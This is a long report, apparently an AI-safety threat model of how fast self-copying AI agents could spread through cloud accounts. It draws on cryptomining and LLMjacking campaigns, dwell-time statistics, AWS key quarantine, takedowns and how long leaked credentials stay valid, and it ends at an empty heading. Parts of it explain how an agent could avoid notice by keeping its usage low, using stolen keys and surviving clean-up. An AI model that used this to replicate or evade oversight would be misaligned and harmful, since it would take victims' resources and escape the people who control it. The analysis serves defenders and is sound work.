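The experiments measure how soon a single key is first used. They do not measure how fast a population of AI copies would grow, because each copy would also have to gain access to another machine on its own.

Suppose an agent needs a week to find a usable key and ten minutes to turn it into a new copy of itself. It makes about one copy a week, so the population grows only if copies survive for more than a week on average. Cutting the ten minutes to one minute would make almost no difference. If the agent found a key every hour instead, it would make about 20 copies a day, and defenders would have to remove each copy within about 70 minutes to stop the growth.

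We can learn little about that search time from mining campaigns, because the mining machines don't search for keys. EleKtra-Leak's operators scanned GitHub with their own tools and used the rented machines only to mine, so adding machines would not have helped them find more keys. The supply depended on how many keys people leaked, and the number of miners rose only slowly during the weeks that Unit 42 watched.

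The theft that Google described yielded thousands of credentials in under six hours, or more than 300 an hour, which gives a rough idea of how fast agents can collect them. But a credential would help an agent copy itself only if the credential still worked and gave access to a suitable machine or the right to rent one. Copies would also compete with each other and with ordinary criminals for the same credentials, and the first to use up an account's quota would leave none for the others.

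## How long does it take before anyone notices?

How long a copy survives depends first on how soon somebody notices it. In the 2026 annual reports from companies that investigate break-ins, the typical dwell time, meaning the time from break-in to detection, is between 3 and 14 days. These figures cover ransomware, spying, data theft and other break-ins together, so they are only a rough guide to how long a coin miner lasts. They are a worse guide to the few intruders who stay for months, and those long stays matter most if the intruder can copy itself.

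### The 2026 dwell-time figures

The best-known figure is from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which reports a median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, of 14 days in 2025. This was up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 416 days of 2011. The report covers only targeted attacks and draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, which Google owns, carried out in 2025 for organisations that had been broken into.

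The spread around that median is wide. About 41.5% of the intrusions were discovered within a week, another 20.1% within a month and 26.7% more within six months. The remaining 11.6% lasted longer, and 0.2% lasted five years or more.

In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim's own staff or tools noticed first, after a median of 9 days. Outsiders such as the police or a security company noticed first in 34% of cases, after about 25 days. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note, after a median of 7 days. Mandiant puts all outsiders in one category, so we can't tell how often a cloud provider noticed first.

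Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of only 3 days, from 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from who its customers are. Sophos was already monitoring the networks in 69% of the cases, and there the median was 2 days. The median was 5 days among organisations that called Sophos in for incident response, or 6 excluding ransomware. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees also made up 84% of the cases.

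SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) relays a third figure that looks very different, IBM's finding that organisations took 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) describes the sample as 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

| Source | Cases | Time to discovery |
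| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophos | Networks it already monitored | Median 2 days |
| Sophos | Incident-response customers | Median 5 days |
| Mandiant | Ransomware | Median 9 days |
| Mandiant | All targeted attacks | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant | Spying, and North Koreans hired under false identities | Median 122 days each |
| IBM, from SecureWorld | 602 breached organisations | Mean 183 days |

IBM's figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a great deal. Mandiant's median is 14 days, but the mean for the same intrusions is roughly 95 days. This estimate uses the midpoint of each range in Mandiant's distribution, except that it assumes cases in the one-to-five-year range averaged two years and the longest cases averaged five. The rest of the gap between Mandiant and IBM probably reflects different samples and methods, since IBM bases its figures on interviews with breached organisations.

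Separate figures for the cloud are harder to find. Mandiant's chapter on cloud break-ins traces 16% of them to stolen credentials but gives no dwell time. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers investigations from the second half of 2025 across several providers. In 45% of cases, the intruders stole data without demanding a ransom, and Google Cloud says these intrusions often lasted a long time. One group linked to Iran kept access to a victim for more than two years. Another, linked to China, went unnoticed for at least 18 months.

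Mining hardly appears in these cases. Only 5% involved hijacked computing resources, and Google Cloud's examples are phishing pages and scam text messages. Criminals still install miners, and the same report describes them doing so about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed. Mining is probably rare in these cases because a company that finds a miner deletes it and disputes the bill, but hires investigators when it fears for its data.

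### What gives a miner away

Mining pays by the number of calculations done, so a miner has reason to run the processor at full load day and night. The load on an ordinary web server rises and falls with its traffic, so a sudden jump to full load that never drops is easy to spot on a graph of processor use. But someone has to be collecting that data, and a company that trains AI models or processes video may already have many machines running at full load.

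Miners' network traffic can also expose them. Most miners join a mining pool, a service that hands out work, collects the results and divides the coins. A miner must keep contacting its pool for as long as it runs, and security companies keep lists of pool addresses. In the AWS campaign of November 2025, GuardDuty detected connections to mining pools, among other signs. A miner can get around the lists by sending its traffic through an intermediate server that isn't listed yet.

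The location of new machines is another clue. Quotas apply to each region separately, so a thief who wants more machines starts them in regions the customer has never used. An automatic alert for any new machine in an unused region would catch this at once. Without the alert, the machines may go unnoticed because nobody at the company has a reason to look there.

Cloud providers usually bill customers only once a month, so many customers set up spending alerts to find out sooner. Those alerts help only if the people who receive them understand them. Morin (2026) advises in *LLMjacking* that security staff as well as the finance department should review any unexpected jump in cloud spending.

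All four signals are strong for a careless miner on a closely watched account. They get weaker as the miner uses less power or as the customer's normal usage grows.

### AMBERSQUID, a miner in neglected services

A mining operation that Sysdig named AMBERSQUID did much of its work in AWS services that customers seldom check. Brucato (2023), in *AWS's Hidden Threat*, describes how it used services meant for building websites, testing code and developing AI models. These services also run on rented computers, but the customer does not start the machines directly. Brucato argues that companies easily overlook these services because they offer less visibility than ordinary rented machines.

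The operation also used ordinary machines, but relying on them alone would have required AWS's approval for a larger quota. Spreading the work over many services avoided this and made cleanup harder, because responders had to find and stop the miners in each service separately. The attackers stored their code inside the victim's own account, and Brucato thinks they did this to avoid alerts about downloads from outside.

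Sysdig discovered AMBERSQUID while checking more than 1.7 million container images on Docker Hub for malicious software, not through a victim's complaint. An automatic scan of the files in one AMBERSQUID image did not flag it, and the mining became obvious only when the researchers ran the image. The attackers had created their first Docker Hub account in May 2022, about 16 months before Sysdig published its findings in September 2023. Some of the accounts were still active then.

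Those 16 months are the age of the whole operation, and Brucato doesn't say how long it lasted in any one customer's account. Some victims may have seen the first bill, deleted everything and told nobody.

The size of that bill is uncertain too. Brucato writes that it could exceed $10,000 a day, but the costs in his own simulation add up to $2,244 a day. He notes that the scripts were not running at full power and often used only some of the available regions, which may explain the higher estimate. Even $2,244 a day comes to about $67,000 a month. A small firm would notice that immediately, but it would add less than 7% to the bill of a company that spends a million dollars a month on cloud services. The attackers' wallets had received about $18,300 in the currencies that Sysdig could value.

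### LLMjacking

A thief who uses someone else's account to run AI models leaves even fewer signs than AMBERSQUID did. The thief starts no machines whose processor use the customer could watch, and connects to no mining pool. The requests go to the same AI service that the customer's own programs may use all day, so the main signs left are the number of requests, where they come from and the bill.

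This makes LLMjacking the closest criminal parallel to an agent-copying AI, which would need someone else's model account if it couldn't pay for its own.

The earliest case in *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the cloud security company Permiso, dates from February 2024. Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" that May. Its first report, reprinted in malware.news' *LLMjacking*, describes intruders who got into a server through a known software flaw, stole cloud credentials from it and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models at the owner's expense. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody stopped it.

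Later estimates are higher. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* attributes to Sysdig an estimate of nearly $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, and Truesec, a Swedish security company, gives a similar figure. These amounts are best read as what heavy use could cost, since neither source lists victims and what they paid. The first estimate is about 20 times the daily cost in Sysdig's AMBERSQUID simulation. At that rate, an LLMjacker who uses as much as the account allows should show up on the bill much sooner than a miner.

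Thieves can use that much because they resell it. Krebs on Security (2024) quotes Ian Ahl of Permiso on the business model, in which a criminal runs a chat service, collects subscriptions and charges the cost of the answers to someone else's account. By 2026 there was an organised market. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. Morin reports that the campaign's operators sold access through Telegram and Discord and took payment in cryptocurrency or by PayPal. Truesec mentions another resale operation involving almost 33,000 internet addresses.

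In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer keys to sell access to Microsoft's hosted AI models.

The trade does not seem to be shrinking. Business Standard (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques the company observed from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This share gives little indication of how many organisations fell victim or for how long.

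#### Forty-two days on a leaked key

Permiso's experiment is the best evidence on how long this kind of abuse can last. On 25 June 2024, the company posted a working AWS key on GitHub, as several of its clients had done by accident. Strangers were trying to reach the account's AI models within minutes and kept trying for six weeks, from 12 different networks.

AWS automatically detected the exposed key and emailed Permiso the same day. It restricted the key on 1 August, but the restriction did not yet cover the service that runs AI models. On 5 August one of the intruders began sending thousands of requests to the models. More than 75,000 succeeded over two days, almost all of them for sexual role-play with a chatbot. AWS blocked further use of the models about 35 hours after these requests began, and about 42 days after the first malicious use of the key.

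AWS and Permiso disagree about these events. AWS told The Stack that it had warned the researchers promptly and that they chose not to act. In SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, AWS added that the test deliberately ignored good security practice. Ahl complained that the restrictions AWS placed on the key did nothing to stop the abuse of its AI service.

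Both are partly right. Someone who could respond knew about the exposed key within a day, so the detection latency was short. The 42 days are closer to the time to containment when the owner does nothing. Real owners sometimes do nothing because the warning goes to an address nobody reads or to an employee who has left.

The timing of the final block matters more for AI replication. Smaller-scale attempts had gone on for nearly six weeks without a block, which came only after a sudden rise in volume. An agent that made one request every ten seconds would make about 8,600 a day, a little under a quarter of the role-play service's rate. Anyone who looked would notice that on an account that normally makes no AI requests, but might not on the account of a company with a busy chatbot.

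Thieves also avoid accounts that record the prompts sent to their models, which makes the thefts harder to study. A popular program for sharing stolen access checks whether an account keeps such records and by default skips it if it does. None of the Permiso clients hit by LLMjacking kept these records, so they could not tell what the thieves had used the models for. Permiso's decoy account is unusual because it did keep them.

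As with mining, there are no dwell-time statistics for LLMjacking. The public cases come largely from decoys and from security companies' clients. Decoys show how quickly thieves arrive, but not how long an ordinary victim takes to notice, because a decoy's owner is watching from the start and decides when to end the test.

### What the median leaves out

Published dwell times cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. They leave out miners that are still running unseen and cases where the customer closed the account without working out what had happened.

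Extortionists pull the median down further because they want the victim to know. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the attack from the attackers, after a median of 5 days. A miner would never tell the victim, and neither would an AI agent trying to stay running. Cases discovered by the victim, at 9 days, or by outsiders, at about 25 days, are a better comparison for these silent intruders.

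Missing records can also make an intrusion look more recent than it is, because investigators date it from the earliest trace they can find, and old traces disappear. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back in, lasted 393 days on average, whereas organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours, so some intrusions that look a week old may have begun long before.

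The median can move in the opposite direction from the share of long intrusions. Between 2024 and 2025, Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14, while the share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%.

This matters a lot for something that copies itself. Suppose defenders find 80 of 100 intrusions, after a median of 5 days, and never find the other 20. The published median would be 5 days, because it includes only the 80 they found.

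Including the other 20 intrusions hardly changes the median. If the 80 cases have a constant chance of discovery each day, defenders will have found half of all 100 intrusions after about 7 days. So even a median that counts all 100 would suggest that the situation was under control.

The mean is very different. With the same constant chance of discovery, the 80 last about 7.2 days each on average. Say that the 20 each run for a year before the machine shuts down for some unrelated reason. The average over all 100 is then

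0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 365 ≈ 79 days.

Suppose each intruder is an AI agent that makes one copy every ten days, or 0.1 a day. The reproduction number is the average number of copies each agent makes, so it depends on the mean survival time. It is 0.1 × 79, or about 7.9, and the population grows fast. More than nine-tenths of the new copies come from the 20 agents that nobody found. Using the published median instead of the mean would give 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and wrongly predict that the population dies out.

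Finding the 80 faster would not help much. Even if defenders removed them instantly, the hidden 20 would keep the reproduction number at 7.3. To bring it below 1 without removing the 80 any faster, defenders would have to remove the hidden 20 within about three weeks on average.

The example may be too pessimistic for two reasons. It assumes that every new copy has the same one-in-five chance of staying hidden, but unwatched accounts may be scarce, and the first copies would take the easiest ones. It also assumes that discoveries are independent, but defenders who find one copy could learn what to look for elsewhere, as happened when AWS's engineers saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts.

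The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the true share. But some of the intrusions that people do find last a long time. If each case lasted for the rough midpoint of its range, as assumed earlier, the 11.6% of Mandiant's cases that lasted more than six months account for about 65% of all the days that intruders spent inside. Even if those cases took the shortest durations in their ranges and all the others took the longest, they would still account for well over a third.

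Mandiant attributes many of the longer stays to spies and fraudulent employees who worked hard to avoid notice. A miner running at full power is easier to notice, and most miners probably don't last as long. An AI agent would have more freedom than a miner to keep its usage low, since it could wait between requests and still copy itself again later.

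## What do cloud providers do about an abused account, and how fast?

A cloud provider may restrict a leaked key within about a minute if the key appears on a site that software scans constantly. The later steps usually take longer, because the provider leaves most of the clean-up to the customer. If the abuser opened the account, no customer will complain, so the provider has to spot the abuse itself.

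Most of the published detail concerns AWS, so other clouds may be faster or slower.

### Catching a leaked key

Secret scanning means automatically searching code for text that looks like a credential. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets on its site in 2024, and it blocks several every minute as developers try to upload them. When GitHub finds a secret in a public project, it automatically notifies the company that issued the secret, if that company belongs to its partner programme. The company then decides what to do. For example, Resend, an email service, may cancel the secret or just warn the customer, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026).

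AWS responds to a leaked key by attaching a *quarantine policy* to the user it belongs to. The policy lists requests that AWS will refuse from that user, such as starting a machine, but the key still works for everything else.

In March 2023, a cloud consultant timed AWS's response by posting a key on GitHub. AWS attached the policy after 67 seconds, and a stranger's software tried the key 13 seconds later, according to Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*. A new restriction takes a short while to reach all of AWS's systems, so a fast thief could still get a few requests through.

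Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) reports a much longer delay. Codatus, which is building a tool to warn companies about such exposures, put working keys in 75 private GitHub projects and made each project public for between one minute and 12 hours. Strangers first used a key after six minutes, but AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to quarantine the keys. Hercz had uploaded his key to a project that was already public, and GitHub may check new uploads sooner than old files in a project that has just become public.

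A thief as fast as the November 2025 miners could have mined for at least four hours with one of Codatus's keys before the quarantine, if the key allowed it, but nobody tried to mine. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, and 126 of those uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys still worked. Thirty-eight of the uses came after the projects were hidden again.

The delay can be even longer. AWS had not responded a week after ramimac.me left a key on GitLab in April 2024, whereas strangers used the keys that Clutch left on GitLab and similar sites within one to five days.

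| Test | Where the key was | Time until AWS restricted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hercz, 2023 | Public GitHub project | 67 seconds |
| Unit 42, 2023 | Public GitHub project | Within 2 minutes |
| ramimac.me, 2024 | Public GitLab project | Not within a week |
| Permiso, 2024 | GitHub | 37 days, though AWS sent a warning the same day |
| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub projects switched from private to public | 4.5 to 9 hours |

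Unit 42 credits AWS with stopping much of the threat from keys exposed in popular code repositories. But scanning for exposed keys cannot catch one that never appears in public, such as a key TeamTNT's worm stole from an infected machine. AWS then has to detect the theft from how the key is used, as it did in November 2025.

### What a quarantine leaves running

The quarantine stops a user from starting new machines or creating new users and keys. AWS designed it to leave the customer's existing resources alone, so a miner already running keeps mining until somebody deletes it.

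AWS has lengthened the list of forbidden requests as thieves have found new uses for stolen keys. The list had 60 entries when AWS applied it to Hercz's key, and the latest version, from March 2026, has 99. The new entries cover several of the neglected services that AMBERSQUID used for mining. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) links one round of additions to earlier attacks.

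The list now also covers requests to AI models, closing the gap that intruders had used in Permiso's experiment. AWS created the current version of the policy about two weeks after that abuse.

Cancelling the key outright would avoid the need for a list, but AWS says it leaves the key active so as not to disrupt the customer's work. The customer's own software may depend on that key to run its website or take payments. Leaving the key active makes sense when an employee posted it by accident an hour ago, but it works less well when a thief has had it for a week and already has machines running.

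The quarantine would reduce the number of copies a self-copying AI agent makes per day, because the agent could no longer start machines with that key. It would not change the other factor in the reproduction number, which is how long each copy runs. Copies already running could keep looking for other keys.

How long leaked keys stay exposed can depend on the person who leaked them, as it did when CISA's AWS keys were public for six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that an employee of a government contractor had put the keys in a public GitHub project and had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks such uploads. GitGuardian's software automatically warns the owners of accounts that expose keys, but he did not respond, so on 15 May 2026 a GitGuardian researcher contacted a journalist.

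The GitHub account went offline soon after the journalist and a security consultant, Philippe Caturegli, notified CISA. Caturegli found that the keys stayed valid for another 48 hours. A thief may not have been able to start machines with them during that time, because a quarantined key still tests as valid. KrebsOnSecurity does not say whether AWS had quarantined the keys.

### Waiting for the customer

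Immediately after the quarantine, AWS opens a support case, posts a notice on the customer's AWS dashboard and emails the account's security contact. Hercz received his email within two minutes of the leak. AWS has sometimes telephoned too. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu, 2019) describes a call that came within minutes of a leak, but the account's owner was in a conference talk and didn't answer.

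Customers can also have these notices sent to the systems their security staff already use, or set up software that acts on the notices automatically, but they have to arrange this before the leak.

The email to Hercz asked him to replace and delete the key, check the account's log and usage for anything he had not authorised, and reply to the support case. If he did not reply, AWS might suspend the account, and he would not be able to apply for a reduction in the bill.

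AWS therefore suspends accounts partly because the customer hasn't answered. Neither its contract nor the part of the email that Hercz reproduces sets a deadline. AWS describes the process without giving times for any step, so we know how fast the early steps happen only from tests like these.

AWS has good reasons to wait before suspending an account. Suspension can take a customer's whole business offline, whereas a few more hours of mining usually costs only money. AWS also can't be sure which machines the thief is using.

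The customer usually has to remove the machines too. In the November 2025 campaign, AWS alerted the affected customers and referred them to guides for cleaning up credentials, rented machines and container clusters. It said the intruders' actions fell on the customer's side of the shared responsibility model. An attack on that scale could leave a customer with hundreds of machines to unlock and delete.

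### Accounts that the abuser opened

When criminals open the accounts themselves, the provider can close an account as soon as it is confident of the abuse, because it has no innocent customer to protect. But this also means no customer will notice a strange bill and report it.

The best-documented case is PURPLEURCHIN, a mining operation that ran on free trials, a practice security researchers call "freejacking". *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how it rotated accounts on GitHub, Heroku, Buddy.works and other services that build and run software for developers.

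Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* attributes the operation to a South African group it named Automated Libra. Unit 42 examined more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data, traced its activity back to August 2019 and found that it had created more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. The group used software to fill in the sign-up forms and get past GitHub's image CAPTCHA.

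The group also signed up for paid services with fake or possibly stolen credit cards and left the bills unpaid. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspected that others were larger. A $190 debt is hardly worth investigating, and a provider might write off many like it before noticing that one group was behind them all.

At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Morin's report had come out on 25 October, so publicity did not stop the group straight away. At four a minute, it would have created all of the roughly 30,000 known accounts outside Heroku in about five days, so it can't have kept up that pace for long unless Unit 42 found only a fraction of the accounts.

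Closing accounts one at a time does little against sign-ups at that rate. The number of accounts open at any moment is roughly the number created per minute times the minutes each one lasts. If four are created every minute and each lasts a day, about 5,800 are open at once. To keep the total below 100, GitHub would have had to close accounts in under 25 minutes on average.

Blocking the sign-ups works better than finding the accounts after they open. Low quotas on new accounts also help, because they limit the computing power each account can use, even though they can't stop someone from opening thousands of them. Thousands of tiny free machines would be of little use to a weight-copying AI agent, though they could suit an agent-copying one.

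Charles Parks's providers did ask him about his odd usage and unpaid bills, but that meant waiting for answers from the thief.

### When somebody complains to the host

A cloud provider can also learn of abuse from an outsider, such as a security researcher who traces an attack to one of the provider's machines. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) found that hosting companies typically learn of a problem only when someone reports it. Some respond vigilantly, some respond slowly, and some neglect the reports. The most extreme are "bulletproof" hosts, which tolerate abuse and ignore complaints.

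Researchers have measured takedown times most directly for domain names, the readable addresses of websites. *INFERMAL* (2025) measures the time from when a malicious web address appears on a blocklist to when someone disables its domain name. The researchers check the address again after about 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, then less and less often for a month. For some names, they also send a report to the registrar, the company that registered the name, which lets them compare how long names last with and without a report.

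*Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) compares how long phishing domains survive at the 20 registrars with the most abuse. It also traces malicious domains to the companies hosting them in order to rate those companies.

These methods leave out the time before anyone notices the abuse. If a domain stays up for three weeks before reaching a blocklist and then disappears within an hour, they record a takedown time of at most an hour. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) makes the same objection to the median times that social media companies publish, which cover only the period from notification to removal.

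Evidence about domain names also applies only partly to rented machines. Disabling a name stops visitors from finding a phishing page, but the server behind it keeps running. A miner or an AI agent may not need a domain name at all.

Differences between hosts matter because an intruder who pays for machines can choose among them. Suppose nine hosts remove an abusive machine within a day of a complaint and a tenth takes 100 days. An intruder who picks hosts at random keeps a machine for about 11 days on average, and one who knows about the tenth keeps it for 100. If the other nine hosts acted faster, the second intruder would not be affected. But even a host that ignores complaints expects payment, so an AI agent without money would still have to steal access or find a free offer there.

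### What connects one provider to another

GitHub and AWS can act together within about a minute of GitHub finding a leaked secret because they agreed in advance on what GitHub would look for and whom it would tell. The arrangement covers only leaked secrets, which GitHub can recognise and AWS can verify. Evidence of suspicious behaviour is harder to share because a pattern that looks odd at one provider may be ordinary at another, and the records may contain customers' private data.

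PURPLEURCHIN ran on several companies' services, and Unit 42 describes no joint action against it. The group had designed its system so that losing one part would not bring down the rest. If GitHub closed all of the group's accounts, the Heroku accounts could keep mining.

There is no public record of several cloud providers removing the same intruder at the same time in any of the campaigns described so far. The closest case is that of TeamTNT's imitators, in which Datadog gave the cloud providers a list of victims. Each provider could then act on its own customers' accounts, but it is unclear whether they did so at the same time. Providers say little publicly about individual customers, so joint removals could have happened without outsiders knowing.

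Criminal cases take longer. A court sentenced Parks about four years after his scheme, and Australian police charged the two alleged TeamPCP members about five months after the group tampered with LiteLLM.

#### Checking who the customer is

Another approach is to make every provider identify its customers. The US Commerce Department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2024), proposed on 29 January 2024, would require American cloud companies to run identification programmes for foreign customers. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the proposal also covers free and trial offers, the kind that PURPLEURCHIN used.

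The rule had still not taken effect in the spring of 2026. Consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* still listed the government as processing the responses. The government may not have abandoned the idea, since a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists the 2021 executive order behind the rule.

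Business groups objected, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse, based on good security practice, would work better than identity checks. The cases here give that argument some support, because someone using a stolen key looks to the provider like a genuine customer who passed any check years ago. Identity checks would do more against mass sign-ups, because 130,000 accounts would need 130,000 convincing identities, or a smaller number reused so often that the provider should notice.

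A newer US rule does control remote access to computing, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to give large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

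Data centres will have to learn more about where their largest customers are based. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A miner with a stolen key, or an AI agent renting one machine in each of many accounts, would stay far below it.

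## Why do campaigns survive clean-up, and what has ended them?

A customer who deletes every miner from an account can find new ones there a week later if the clean-up missed even one way for the intruder to get back in. Even a perfect clean-up protects only that customer, and the campaign continues elsewhere. Campaigns have more often ended, or shrunk a great deal, after losing a *shared dependency*, which is something external that all the infected machines need, such as a service that turns their work into money.

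### Ways back in

Smominru, a worm that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on Windows computers in 2019, had several ways back into a machine. According to Kaspersky's *Smominru botnet infects 4,700 new PCs daily*, it created a new user with administrator rights on each one. Deleting the miner left that user in place. The attackers in the AWS campaign of November 2025 also created an extra user. Defenders therefore have to find out when the break-in happened and check every account and key created since then.

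The worm also set up tasks that ran on a schedule or whenever the machine started. SOC Prime's *Smominru Botnet Rises Again* gives these leftovers as the reason the infection returned to about a quarter of systems after removal. Guardicore Labs, which studied the worm first-hand, thought the machines probably still lacked a software update, so the worm could get in the same way as before. Both explanations may be right. The first calls for searching each machine for leftovers, and the second for installing the update, which Guardicore Labs says is often complicated in large data centres.

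If the infection returned to a quarter of the cleaned systems, cleaning worked on most of them. But it did little to stop the campaign, which was infecting about 4,700 new computers a day.

Some malware makes the first clean-up harder. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked access to security websites. Owners had to get the repair tools some other way. The deletion protection in the November 2025 campaign was a milder obstacle.

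Public accounts seldom include how soon an intruder came back. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a website owner who kept deleting a miner from the site's pages, but it returned "several days later". The owner could not work out how the attacker was getting in.

The dates are much clearer for Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security, the company that had tracked TeamTNT. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) begins its timeline in late February 2026, when attackers stole a powerful access token from Trivy's automated build system. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

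The attackers returned 18 days later, on 19 March, and used the credentials they still had to publish an infected version of Trivy. They also altered two related tools that other companies' build systems ran automatically. The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, although one of the altered tools remained a risk to users until early the next morning. Less than three days later, the attackers published two more infected versions and made some of Aqua's private code public.

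Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* suggests how the attackers may have kept their access after the first clean-up. The Trivy team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of cancelling them all at once, so an attacker with one token that still worked could have used it to steal the replacements. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises cancelling every credential at once before issuing any new ones. This is safer, but everything that relies on those credentials stops working until they are replaced.

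### How long leaked secrets keep working

An intruder who has copied a credential can often wait years before using it. GitGuardian scanned public code on GitHub and found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). In January 2026 it retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian does not say how many secrets it retested.

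The share of leaked secrets that still work falls slowly with age. GitGuardian found that 77% of the secrets from 2025 still worked, compared with 70% of those from 2024 and 66% of those from 2023. If the years are comparable, owners who cancel a leaked secret mostly do so within about a year, and a secret that still works after that tends to keep working.

These figures cover every kind of secret, and cloud keys may not follow the same pattern. A secret that passes the test can still be of little use to a thief, since a quarantined AWS key also tests as valid.

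Owners leave secrets active largely because they fear breaking something. A company may have copied one credential into many programs, and any program it forgets to update will fail when the old credential stops working. On machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2.0, the npm worm of November 2025, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

The long life of leaked secrets helps an intruder who holds many of them. Suppose an intruder has *n* keys, each with the same chance *p* of still working, and that owners cancel them independently. Then

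chance that at least one key works = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an intruder holds ten keys and each has a 64% chance of still working, which is GitGuardian's figure, the chance that all ten have stopped working is about 1 in 27,000. Even if each key had only a 10% chance of still working, the intruder would have a 65% chance of holding at least one that worked. To reduce that to 5%, the owners would need about a 99.5% chance of cancelling each key.

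Assuming that keys are cancelled independently overstates the intruder's chances of keeping access, because a company that discovers a theft may cancel all its keys together. Ten keys from ten companies are therefore more useful to the intruder than ten from one.

Stolen collections also contain many secrets that don't work. GitGuardian analysed what Shai-Hulud 2.0 took from 6,943 machines and counted 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760, or 11%, still worked. That share is much lower than 64% partly because the 64% is a share of secrets already confirmed as working. Many of the working secrets were GitHub tokens, which don't let the holder rent computers from a cloud provider. But this one worm still gave its operators thousands of working secrets they could use to get back into other people's systems.

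Warning owners one at a time often fails. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site. About 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then told the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and the authorities revoked all the affected ones. They could do this even though hundreds of owners had not acted, because each website depended on a certificate authority.

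### A study of a million mining programs

*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on what stops miners. The study analyzed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.23 million as miners or programs that helped to run them. It covers malware on any kind of computer, including home PCs, but not mining inside web browsers.

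A mining program has to send its mining pool payment details. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted these details by examining mining programs and running them in isolation. They grouped programs into campaigns if, for example, they used the same wallet or came from the same server. Then they looked up how much the pools had paid each wallet.

Researchers found 2,235 campaigns that had earned about 741,000 Monero coins in total, at least 4.37% of those in circulation. The true share is probably higher, because one pool popular with criminals does not publish its payments. The researchers valued the coins at roughly $58 million, but nobody knows when the criminals sold them or at what price.

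The ten highest-earning campaigns took about 60% of the coins, and the largest alone took 22%, worth around $20 million. Nine in ten campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each.

#### Bans by mining pools

In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported criminal wallets to the largest pools. In October, two wallets belonging to the top-earning campaign were banned. Machines had connected to them from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. The operator moved to another pool. The campaign's income then fell considerably, but Monero also changed its mining calculation the same month as the ban, so the ban may not have caused much of the drop.

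Another campaign, with machines at more than 13,000 addresses, also switched pools after a ban. It was still earning after the October change.

Some pools refused to ban anyone. One that cooperated would block only wallets with many connected machines, and operators could hide how many they had by routing them through one machine. Miners depend on pools, but a pool is easy to replace, and about half of all campaigns had already used more than one.

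#### Changes to the currency itself

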